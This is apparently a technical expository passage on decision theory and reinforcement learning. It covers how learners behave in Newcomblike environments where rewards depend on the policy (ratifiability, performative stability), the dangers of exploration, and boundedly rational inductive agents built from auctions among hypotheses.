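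Some of these courses of action are dangerous. If one has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. That chance goes to zero as the attempts continue. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only dangers that are accessible on a positive fraction of rounds, not all those accessible infinitely often. Inq and Thompson sampling both try everything in this sense, even where the assumption about rewards fails.

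A Bayesian agent can avoid this by giving up optimality. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can take a reliable 0.5 or try an action that yields 0 at first and may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown round. On the first round, a single try raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries again on round 100 and gets 0, another try would have a value below 0.46, so it never tries again. It may miss a much better payoff forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given how dangerous exploration can be.

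ADT escapes the theorem for a different reason. Its list of embedders is finite, so it doesn't need to guard against every computable environment. But a version with the growing list that Appel wanted would also have to try everything if it were asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. Mentee asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's action, and otherwise follows its own best estimate. If Mentee doesn't become ever more farsighted, its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its chance of asking goes to zero. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) reports simulations in a small grid with traps, where Mentee outperformed asymptotically optimal agents because they often fell into the traps. Mentee's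 safety depends on the mentor avoiding disasters, but the mentor can be far from optimal.

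## Reinforcement learners whose rewards depend on their policy

The guarantees for Inq and Thompson sampling concern environments that respond only to the agent's actions. The predictor in Newcomb's problem also responds to how likely the agent was to take them. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study what ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms converge to in such environments. They prove that if a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it uses only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. A ratifiable policy can be much worse than the best one, and some learners never settle on a policy.

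The paper's practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose that in a trial the car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may prevent enough accidents in the trial to be worth the longer journeys. But once such cars are common and known to be careful, other drivers may start cutting them off, making journeys even longer and removing some of the safety benefit. The trial misses this effect because it only compares the two actions, while other drivers respond to the car's policy.

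### Learners that estimate the value of actions

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a *Markov decision process*, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, both may also depend on the policy π, where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards are bounded. The environment may respond to the policy in any way, rational or not. Bell and colleagues see this as an advantage over game theory, since most people, for example, don't reason rationally about small chances of a car crash.

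Most of their examples have a single state, so the learner faces the same choice every time and only the current reward matters. A *value-based* learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) for each action. After taking *a* and receiving reward *r*, it changes the estimate to

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+\alpha r.$$

If the learning rate α is 1/*n* on the *n*th trial of an action, the estimate is the average of all rewards from that action. When there are several states, Q-learning, a common method, adds the discounted value of the best action in the next state to each reward.

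The learner then turns its estimates into a policy. With probability 1 − ε, an *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate; otherwise it explores. A *softmax* learner takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$. It randomizes less as the temperature τ falls, and concentrates on the action with the highest estimate as τ approaches zero. The estimates of both learners don't record which policy the learner was following when it received a reward.

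### Why a limit must be ratifiable

Let $q_\pi(a)$ be the true expected reward for action *a* while the agent follows π. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability maximizes $q_\pi$. The idea comes from philosophers who distinguish a decision from the act it selects and hold that a decision is rational only if its acts are best given that decision. In a Newcomblike decision process, the policy is the decision and the sampled action is the act.

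The main theorem assumes that the learner's probability of taking an action with a nearly maximal estimated value approaches 1, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy. Any policy to which the learner converges is then strongly ratifiable in every state that it visits infinitely often. If the limiting policy gave an inferior action positive probability in such a state, the learner's estimates would eventually rank that action lower, and its probability of taking that action would approach 0, which contradicts the assumed limit.

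A learner must keep exploring forever to estimate the value of every action accurately. If it explores only finitely often, it may never discover that an unused action is better. The policy it converges to must still be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the actions the learner continues to take are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

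A problem can have several ratifiable policies. Bell and colleagues consider a coordination game against an opponent who draws from the same policy as the agent. The agent's reward is 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable. So is choosing *a* with probability 1/3, which gives both actions an expected reward of 2/3. The theorem permits all three policies as limits, although their expected rewards are 2, 1 and 2/3.

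The even mixture in the matching game, where SADT earned 0.5 instead of 1, is also ratifiable. When the opponent mixes evenly, each move has a 50 percent chance of matching, so neither is better.

A ratifiable policy can do even worse. In another example from the paper, action 1 yields $1-100(p-\tfrac12)^2$ and action 2 yields $-100(p-\tfrac12)^2$, where *p* is the probability of action 1. The best policy has *p* = 0.505 and an expected reward of about 0.50. But action 1 always yields exactly 1 more than action 2, so a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to *p* = 1, where its reward is −24.

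### Learning to two-box

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*, the learner's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing yields $1,000,000*p* on average and two-boxing yields $1,000 more, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing and its average payoff falls towards $1,000, as happened with Garrabrant's exploring agent.

For a softmax learner with up-to-date estimates, the difference of $1,000 determines *p* at each temperature:

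| Temperature | Probability of one-boxing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.475 | $475,546 |
| $1,000 | 0.269 | $269,672 |
| $100 | 0.00005 | $1,045 |

The learner earns less as it more reliably chooses the action with the higher estimate, even though its estimates are correct at every temperature. In Bell and colleagues' version, which has smaller payoffs, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. Since always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy, a learner that keeps exploring can't converge to the best policy, always one-boxing.

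This result holds only if the predictor predicts the agent's policy. In most versions of the problem, the predictor instead predicts the action with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues note that these versions are ordinary Markov decision processes. With 99 percent accuracy, one-boxing yields $990,000 on average and two-boxing yields $11,000, so the same learner would learn to one-box.

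### Where the paper assumes continuity

A Newcomblike decision process is *continuous* if its transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy. This condition isn't in the statement of the convergence theorem, but the paper uses it for three supporting results.

When rewards depend on the policy, there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor pays $1,000,000 only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is strictly greater than one half. The agent does better as this probability falls toward one half, but it loses the million at one half itself, so no policy is best.

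Continuity also helps justify the assumption about accurate estimates. The paper's appendix shows that Q-learning and two related methods satisfy this assumption in every continuous problem if the learner stores a separate estimate for each action in each state, explores infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates. Past rewards come from earlier policies, so they reliably indicate the rewards under the limiting policy only if similar policies have similar rewards.

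Every continuous problem has a strongly ratifiable policy. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a set of points to each point. In a problem with one state, the natural map takes each policy to the set of policies that use only the best actions under the original policy. A policy that belongs to its own set is ratifiable.

Death in Damascus shows why the map must allow sets. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability *p*, Death goes there with the same probability, and surviving is worth 10. Staying then yields 10(1 − *p*) and fleeing to Aleppo yields 10*p*. The best response is to stay when *p* is below one half and to flee when it is above. At one half, every policy is a best response, including the even mixture, which is therefore ratifiable. If Death instead went to Damascus whenever *p* was at least one half and to Aleppo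 otherwise, every policy would give the agent at least a one-half chance of choosing the same city as Death. The best response would be to always choose the other city, so no policy would be ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic in many cases. An environment with access to the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities from it, but it can estimate them by running the code repeatedly. This argument also covers predictors with a threshold. For example, a predictor might sample the agent 101 times and fill the box if most samples one-box. The probability that it fills the box then rises steeply but continuously with *p*, from about 2 percent at *p* = 0.4 to 50 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.6.

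ADT's 2016 theorem used a similar continuity condition to support a stronger claim, that the agent's limit is at least as good as every candidate. For the learners in the 2021 paper, continuity shows only that a limit is consistent with itself. The matching game refuted ADT's theorem but is compatible with this weaker conclusion. With the right embedder, ADT also credits "always one-box" with the full box, whereas ratifiability holds the prediction fixed while comparing actions, so one-boxing gets no such credit.

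### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, but an ε-greedy learner whose exploration rate falls to zero always strongly favours one city, so its policy never converges.

A softmax learner can mix evenly, so Bell and colleagues construct a harder example for it, the *Repellor Problem*. There are three actions, arranged in a circle. The expected reward for action *i* is

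$$\pi(a_{i+1})+4\cdot 13^3\,\pi(a_i)\prod_j\bigl(\pi(a_j)-\tfrac14\bigr),$$

where the second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least one quarter. When the learner strongly favours one action, the first term makes the previous action in the circle look best, so the learner keeps moving round. Near the even mixture, the second term rewards whichever action it already favours. At probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, for example, the rewards are about 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88, which pushes the learner further from the centre.

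The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, and the paper proves that a broad class of learners, including softmax learners with falling temperatures, almost surely never converges in this problem. The problem is continuous, which ensures that a consistent policy exists but not that learning leads to it.

Softmax learners do converge in many other problems if the temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested this in a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3 and earns 6.67. The temperature on step *n* was $n^{-\alpha}$ for various exponents α, with 20,000 runs for most values and 510,000 for each of those between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps. (A learner that always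 went there would value it at 5.)

Slow cooling succeeded reliably, and the success rate had a kink at α = 0.5 that persisted across experiments. The paper doesn't explain the kink. One possible reason is that random errors in an average of *n* rewards shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, so if the temperature shrinks faster than that, these errors can determine which action the learner takes.

The paper also has results on how often a learner takes each action when its policy doesn't converge. These cover single-state problems and learners that become almost deterministic, such as ε-greedy ones. If the frequencies converge, every action with positive limiting frequency must have the same expected reward when the agent is almost certain to take that action. In the modified Death in Damascus, always staying yields 0 and always fleeing yields 5, so the learner can't divide its time between the cities in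 any fixed proportion.

An ε-greedy learner that averages past rewards could instead end up in Aleppo almost all the time. Occasional trials of Damascus would each yield 10, because Death would expect the learner in Aleppo. The learner would then switch to Damascus, but Death would now expect it there, and a few rewards of 0 would send it back to Aleppo. These switches would become rarer as exploration did, and the average payoff would approach 5 instead of the 6.67 available from mixing.

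Even the frequencies of the agent's moves seem not to converge in *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent samples its move from the agent's own policy. The evidence is five runs with a softmax learner and five with an ε-greedy learner whose ε stayed at 0.01. The ε-greedy learner kept switching moves, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither learner converges but have no proof.

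In this game, failing to converge may be better than converging. The only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which averages −3 per game. Always playing rock would draw every game and earn 0, but a learner can't settle on it because it wins whenever it tries paper. The ε-greedy learner averages about −0.09 per game while it favours a single move.

### Learning the value of a whole policy

Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could avoid these failures by estimating the payoff as a function of its policy, but they leave open how practical this is. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one such method converges. An environment is performative if it changes in response to the policy. A *performatively stable* policy is optimal in the environment it brings about. A *performatively optimal* policy has the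 highest payoff when each policy is evaluated in the environment that it brings about. Performative stability is the same as strong ratifiability in problems with one state, if the payoff omits the extra term that Chen and Huang add.

Earlier algorithms hold the environment fixed while they improve the policy, then let the environment respond and repeat. They converge to stable policies at best. Chen and Huang's algorithm changes the policy slightly in opposite directions, measures what each version earns in its own environment, and moves towards the better one. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability *p* = 0.5 could try 0.51 and 0.49. The first earns $510,490 on average and the second $490,510, so the agent should one-box more often. This comparison requires the predictor to respond to each version separately.

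A method of this kind could get stuck on a policy that is better than nearby policies but not the best overall. In the coordination game, small improvements lead to "always *b*" from any starting point where *a* has a probability below 1/3. Chen and Huang therefore add a bonus for randomness, with weight λ, to the payoff. With λ = 1.5, the sum of payoff and bonus in the coordination game has a single peak, where the agent takes *a* with probability 0.91. The agent can reach this peak from any starting point, but its payoff there is about 1.66 instead of 2.

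Their theorem guarantees that the algorithm comes within any small error *e* of the best policy for the payoff with the bonus included, after a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as 1/*e*⁴. The theorem assumes that the environment responds continuously and smoothly, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the bonus is large relative to the environment's sensitivity. In a simulation, the algorithm outperformed repeated retraining, both with the bonus and without it.

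Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, also rank whole policies. Their agent faced boxes worth $1 and $10 and a predictor of accuracy *x*. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, it one-boxed when *x* was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. This is the best policy because, per unit increase in *p*, the probability of one-boxing, the agent gains an expected $10(2*x* − 1) from the $10 box and loses $1 from the other. The agent received the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment shows that it can calculate the best policy but not that it can learn it.

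*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies Bayesian agents that have to learn such facts. These agents hold beliefs about universes that contain both themselves and their environment, and can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. The paper proves that their predictions converge to the true probabilities if their prediction model satisfies a "grain of truth" condition (roughly, that the model gives the truth some weight from the start). Accurate predictions alone don't ensure good choices, since the value-based learner in Newcomb's problem has accurate estimates and still ends up with $1,000.

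### Stability without continuity

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the continuity assumption by considering mixtures of policies. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the mixture, and the environment responds to that policy. In the version of Death in Damascus with a threshold, no single policy is ratifiable, but the agent could alternate between a policy that stays with probability 0.50 and one that stays with probability 0.49. Its average reward would be 4.95, compared with 5 for always choosing the same city against the same sequence of responses. Using policies closer to the threshold would make this difference as small as desired.

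Mandal proves that a simple algorithm finds mixtures of this kind in any environment, even a discontinuous one. In each state, the algorithm raises the probabilities of actions with high estimated values, making larger changes in states it visits more often. The mixture of all the policies it has used approaches *local stability*, which means that no alternative policy would do better on average when states are weighted by how often the agent already visits them. After *T* rounds, switching to another policy would improve this average by at most a constant times 1/√*T*.

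*Global stability* also accounts for how switching to the alternative policy changes which states the agent visits. With several states, even mixtures may not attain it. Mandal's example is a chain of stages, each with one safe and one risky action. Either action 1 is safe at every stage or action 2 is, and the environment uses whichever arrangement gives the deployed policy the lower chance of survival.

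With two stages and a risky action that is always fatal, any policy survives with probability at most 1/4, which it achieves by choosing each action with equal probability at both stages. One of the two arrangements must occur at least half the time, and a policy that always took the safe action for that arrangement would survive at least half the time against the same sequence of environments. So every mixture leaves a possible gain of at least 1/4 in the probability of survival. The equal-probability policy can still be locally stable if both arrangements occur equally often, because changing the action at only one stage gains nothing on average, and the improvement comes from changing both stages together.

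A second algorithm gets close to global stability if the policy can change the transition probabilities only within a narrow range, of size $\epsilon_P$. They may still jump within that range, and rewards may vary in any way. With γ as the discount factor, the possible gain then falls to at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

This guarantee is often weak. With γ = 0.9 and $\epsilon_P$ = 0.01, the bound is 9, while no policy can have a value above 10. Mandal also proves that some gain of order $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$ must remain, but only for learners with a limited number of trials. With unlimited data, the chain example still rules out complete global stability, but the gain it guarantees is much smaller because it is proportional to $\epsilon_P^2$.

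Like ratifiability, both kinds of stability compare alternatives in the environments that the agent's existing policies produced. Always two-boxing is therefore stable in both senses, even though always one-boxing would earn nearly a thousand times as much.

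## A button that always promises to improve

ADT can one-box where these learners two-box, but only if the right embedder is on its list. Appel uses a simple example to show why optimism fails on an infinite list of every embedder that a program could describe, even though such a list would seem to be the safest.

An agent can press a button or leave it alone. In embedder $E_0$, every press gives a reward of 1. In $E_1$, the first press gives an electric shock and every later press gives a reward of 1. In general, the first *n* presses in $E_n$ give shocks before the rewards start, and in $E_\infty$ every press gives a shock.

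Suppose that $E_\infty$ is true, that a shock gives a reward of 0, and that leaving the button alone gives 0.5. The first shock rules out $E_0$, but in $E_1$ the next press gives 1, so an optimistic agent presses again. After *k* shocks, $E_k$ still fits every observation so far, and in $E_k$ the next press gives 1. The agent therefore presses on every round and gets a reward of 0 each time.

ADT's reality filter is stricter than the example assumes, since the example keeps an embedder until one of its predictions fails. Once the inductor expects another shock, $E_k$ passes the filter only while ADT is unlikely to press the button, like the false embedder that repeatedly passed in the earlier example with two actions. By this argument, which isn't Appel's, ADT would press the button only rarely.

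However, the argument requires the inductor's estimates to be accurate for every embedder at once. If its error on each embedder shrinks to zero and the list is finite, all the errors are small after some round. There may be no such round when the list is infinite, and an optimistic agent tends to choose an embedder that the inductor still overrates.

### What a finite list costs

If the list contains only $E_0$ to $E_{99}$ and $E_\infty$, even the simple optimist stops after 100 shocks. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves more generally that an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally for any finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true one.

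Bayesian agents don't always manage this, even if they give every environment in the class a positive probability. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the button always pays 1 and a 99 percent chance that it always gives shocks, and each round counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. Pressing has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 0.05 and an expected cost of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The agent therefore never presses and never learns what the button does, whereas an optimist would find out by pressing it once.

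The 2012 paper extends its result to random environments and to *compact* classes. Roughly, a class is compact if, for any desired accuracy, a finite number of environments can approximate all its members. The button's embedders don't form such a class if approximation means giving similar payoffs after every possible history, because after *m* shocks, $E_m$ gives 1 for the next press and every later embedder gives 0.

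A finite list may leave out the true environment. If the button starts giving rewards only after 150 shocks, an agent whose list stops at $E_{99}$ stops pressing after 100 and loses 0.5 on every round from then on. Any agent that stops pressing for good makes the same mistake in some $E_n$, and an agent that never stops pressing does badly in $E_\infty$.

An agent can do well in all of them by pressing at longer and longer intervals. If it presses on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on until a press earns a reward, its average loss in $E_\infty$ tends to zero. In $E_{150}$ it gets its first reward on the 151st press, in round 22,801, and can press on every round after that.

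### Penalising complicated embedders

A commenter on Appel's write-up suggested penalising embedders for their complexity, borrowing from algorithms for *bandit problems* with infinitely many options. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the payoff of the one it chose.

The penalty's effect depends on whether it fades. For example, writing *n* in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ digits, so the agent might subtract 0.05 per digit from the payoff in $E_n$. After 1,024 shocks, the next embedder scores 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the agent stops pressing. It would then miss a button that pays after 5,000 shocks, just as it would with a finite list.

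If the penalty on round *t* is instead $1/\log_2 t$ per digit, the agent is willing to press after *k* shocks when

$$1-\frac{\log_2 k}{\log_2 t}>0.5,\qquad\text{that is, when } k<\sqrt t.$$

It then receives about √*t* shocks by round *t*, much like the agent that presses on square-numbered rounds. The embedders remain available forever, but the more complicated ones come into use later.

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* presents an algorithm of this general kind. It learns from a countably infinite collection of strategies, called experts, which may include every program for some computer. According to the paper, the method also gives the first algorithm for bandit problems with infinitely many options in which the payoffs needn't be random. The proven convergence rate is $t^{-1/10}$, which can be improved to nearly $t^{-1/3}$. Leaving constants aside, reaching an error of 0.1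 takes ten billion rounds at the first rate and about a thousand at the second.

The constants can be enormous, though. *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* considers a good strategy that takes 500 bits to write down. Its initial weight is $2^{-500}$, which makes the bounds "irrelevant in practice".

The learner in *Computable universal online learning* (2025) adds experts gradually. It works in blocks that double in length (2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on), and starts afresh in block *k* with equal weights on the first *k* experts. Expert 20 joins only after about a million rounds, but this delay is fixed, so its effect on the average shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

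### Promises and tests

Such algorithms aim for low regret, and calculating regret requires assigning payoffs to actions that the agent didn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this standard for agents that the environment can predict. In their *simplified adversarial offer*, the first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 if it doesn't. A deterministic agent can get at most 0.5. If it always takes the first option, the second would apparently have paid 1 every time. However the agent divides its choices, its average regret is at least 0.25.

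An agent can avoid this regret by randomizing in a way the environment can't predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on that. They also show that an agent can have low regret and still get a low reward. In a version of Newcomb's problem, action 1 gives a reward of 0.25 + *p*/2 and action 2 gives *p*/4 more, where *p* is the agent's probability of taking action 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25, while one that always takes action 1 gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25.

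Their alternative is the *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA), which doesn't need to know the payoffs of actions it didn't take. In each round, the agent chooses an option and gives an estimate $e_t$ of the reward $r_t$ it will get. A *hypothesis* also chooses an option and gives an estimate $e^h_t$, called a promise. The options can change from round to round, and the set of hypotheses can be infinite.

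The agent must meet two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

On its own, this is easy to satisfy by always estimating zero. The second condition, *coverage*, rules that out. An agent *rejects* a hypothesis on any round when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does so infinitely often, it must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendation on some set of rounds *M*. The hypothesis's record on these tests is

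$$R_T(h)=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-e^h_t),$$

and on the rounds when the agent rejects it, this record must go to minus infinity. The agent can keep ignoring a high promise only if the tests keep producing evidence against it.

The hypothesis "leave the button alone", with a promise of 0.5, always has a record of zero, so a BRIA can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore always at least 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, its average reward must be at least 0.5 too. If the button only gives shocks, the agent must almost always leave it alone.

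The hypothesis "press" has a promise of 1. If the button starts giving rewards after 150 shocks, the hypothesis's record can never fall below −150. The agent can't reject it forever, so the agent's average reward approaches 1. The same hypothesis works for every $E_n$, because the agent doesn't need to know in advance how many shocks there will be.

The promises also prevent unfair comparisons. Suppose an agent picks a number from a list each round and receives that number as its reward. It tests a good rule, "take the largest", only when every number is below 0.5, and a worse rule only when larger numbers are available. The worse rule then has the higher average reward. With promises, the agent judges each rule by comparing its rewards with what it promised on the rounds when it was tested.

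### An auction for the right to choose

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids its promise, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate of that reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, while the average amount handed out per round must go to zero.

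Wealth can't become negative, so the total of the winning bids can exceed the total rewards by at most the total allowances. Averaged over all rounds, this excess goes to zero, which gives the first condition. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid but loses, it must have too little wealth to bid the full amount it promises. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests, which gives the second condition.

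The paper doesn't apply the auction to the button, but the calculation is simple. Let hypothesis 1 be "leave the button alone", promising 0.5, and hypothesis 2 be "press", promising 1. The allowance of hypothesis *i* on round *t* is $1/(ti^2)$, one of the paper's examples, and hypothesis 1 wins any ties. From round 2 onwards, hypothesis 1 can always bid 0.5, so hypothesis 2 needs more than that to win. It has 0.52 after round 4, so it wins round 5, pays everything it has, and the agent gets a shock. Hypothesis 2 then has to save up again each time, and its next wins are in rounds 34 and 249.

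A more generous allowance of $1/(\sqrt t\,i^2)$ also satisfies the requirements, but leads to much more testing:

| Allowance | Presses if the button never pays | Shocks in the first million rounds | First payment if the button pays after 10 shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(ti^2)$ | Rounds 5, 34, 249, ... | 7 | After about 2 billion rounds |
| $1/(\sqrt t\,i^2)$ | Rounds 4, 9, 16, 25, ... | 999 | Round 144 |

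Once the button gives a reward, hypothesis 2 earns enough to bid its full promise of 1, and the agent presses on every later round. Both schedules satisfy the criterion, so the criterion does not determine how many shocks the agent should accept to find out sooner.

Even infinitely many hypotheses that recommend pressing do little harm. Suppose hypotheses 2, 3, 4 and so on all recommend it, and the button never gives a reward. With the smaller allowance, they together receive about 9.3 in the first million rounds. Each shock costs the winner at least 0.5, so there can be at most 18 shocks in that time. Optimism fails on Appel's infinite list because each new embedder gets a free trial, whereas hypotheses in the auction must pay for each trial from a limited common budget.

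### The cost of testing everything

The agent can compute an auction with infinitely many hypotheses because it can introduce them gradually and ignore those that haven't yet received any money. If a program can list the hypotheses and each needs at most on the order of *g*(*t*) steps on round *t*, a BRIA can run in *g*(*t*)*q*(*t*) steps, where *q* may grow as slowly as desired, provided *q* itself isn't too hard to compute.

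A BRIA needs the extra factor of computing time if its class contains every hypothesis that runs within the time limit. If the agent also ran within that limit, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis in every round where it has at least two options and its estimate is below 1, and would never test it.

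### Options with known or random payoffs

Suppose that on each round $t$, one option is certain to give a reward of at least $L_t$ if the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify this option and compute $L_t$. Then the average reward of a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses is, in the limit, at least the average of the $L_t$. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $L_t$. The option always gives at least the promised reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

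This covers several problems in which ADT or earlier agents did badly. A BRIA learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. In the matching game, a deterministic BRIA whose opponent copies its distribution matches every time and earns 1, compared with 0.5 for SADT. In the shiny box problem, a BRIA averages at least $10, compared with $5.05 for the argmax agent. In Appel's game of chicken, it averages at least the 0.8 it could get by swerving, while ADT gets 0.729 against a copy of itself.

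A similar theorem holds if an option has random payoffs with a mean $\mu_t$ that the hypotheses can compute. The proof uses a hypothesis that promises slightly less than the mean, so its record rises in the long run. If it promised exactly the mean, it could build up large losses through bad luck.

The payoffs can also be merely unpredictable for the agent. For example, suppose it can take either a known amount or the $2^t$th binary digit of π, and the known amounts alternate between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent can't predict the digits any better than a coin toss, it learns to take the digit when the known amount is 0.3 and the known amount when it is 0.7, so its average payoff approaches 0.6.

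### Cooperation without a future

When two BRIAs play a game repeatedly, the guarantee for known payoffs ensures that each gets at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can secure with a fixed move whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, this is 0.3, the payoff when both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any joint pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern as close to it as desired. In the prisoner's dilemma, some pair therefore converges to almost constant cooperation, with a payoff of nearly 0.7.

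Results like this are common for repeated games in which players fear future punishment, but a BRIA considers only the current round. Cooperation lasts because the proof has both players test defection on the same rare rounds. If each player estimates a reward of, say, 0.6, a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises more than 0.6 gets 0.3 in every test, so its record keeps falling.

The theorem therefore shows that cooperation satisfies the criterion, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation from two agents designed separately, because in the proof the players coordinate their tests in advance. The paper leaves open whether BRIAs' frequencies of play converge to the usual equilibria of game theory.

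### What replaces continuity

None of these theorems assumes continuity. The 2016 theorem on ADT required it because the agent's payoff had to be inferred from the payoffs of candidates that behave almost alike. When a BRIA tests a hypothesis, it does exactly what the hypothesis recommends, and the theory uses only the resulting rewards. The theorems therefore hold even if the rewards jump at a threshold or the agent's behaviour doesn't converge.

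In return, the guarantee is weaker, because it concerns long-run averages and sets no deadline. Like a policy that is weakly optimal in the sense of Lattimore and Hutter, a BRIA can make serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. Since it must keep testing and considers only the current reward, it has no protection against irreversible mistakes.

It also need not do as well as every strategy an agent could have followed from the start. Newcomb's problem shows the difference. Oesterheld and colleagues use the theorem on known payoffs to conclude that BRIAs one-box. This is correct if the prediction is always accurate, because one-boxing then reliably pays $1,000,000.

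In the repeated version with a logical inductor as predictor, the same theorem has the opposite effect if the agent can look up the inductor's current probability of one-boxing. The agent then knows what two-boxing would pay, and must match that payoff on average. One-boxing always pays $1,000 less, so the agent must two-box on almost every round. It ends up with about $1,000 per round, as the older exploring agents do.

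### Longer sequences of actions

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a combinatorial auction, in which hypotheses can bid on several decisions together, could let the agent optimize across rounds. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) describe another market that handles delayed rewards, though they don't present it as an extension of BRIA theory. They place BRIA in a tradition of learning algorithms that choose actions through internal markets, going back to John Holland's "bucket brigade".

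In the "deep market", small programs bid for the right to act and collect the reward. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, so a program can profit from an action with no immediate reward if the next program will pay to act in the resulting situation. Suppose the first press of a button gives no reward but makes the second press give a reward of 1. A hypothesis that pays for the first press gets nothing back in the BRIA auction, but in the deep market it could sell the right to the second press for up to 1.

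Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also allow an infinite collection of programs, which they add one at a time, each with a starting allowance. At equilibrium, each program has an incentive to bid the full value of the current situation, including later rewards. The BRIA theorems, by contrast, hold for any sequence of rewards and don't require the bids to reach an equilibrium.
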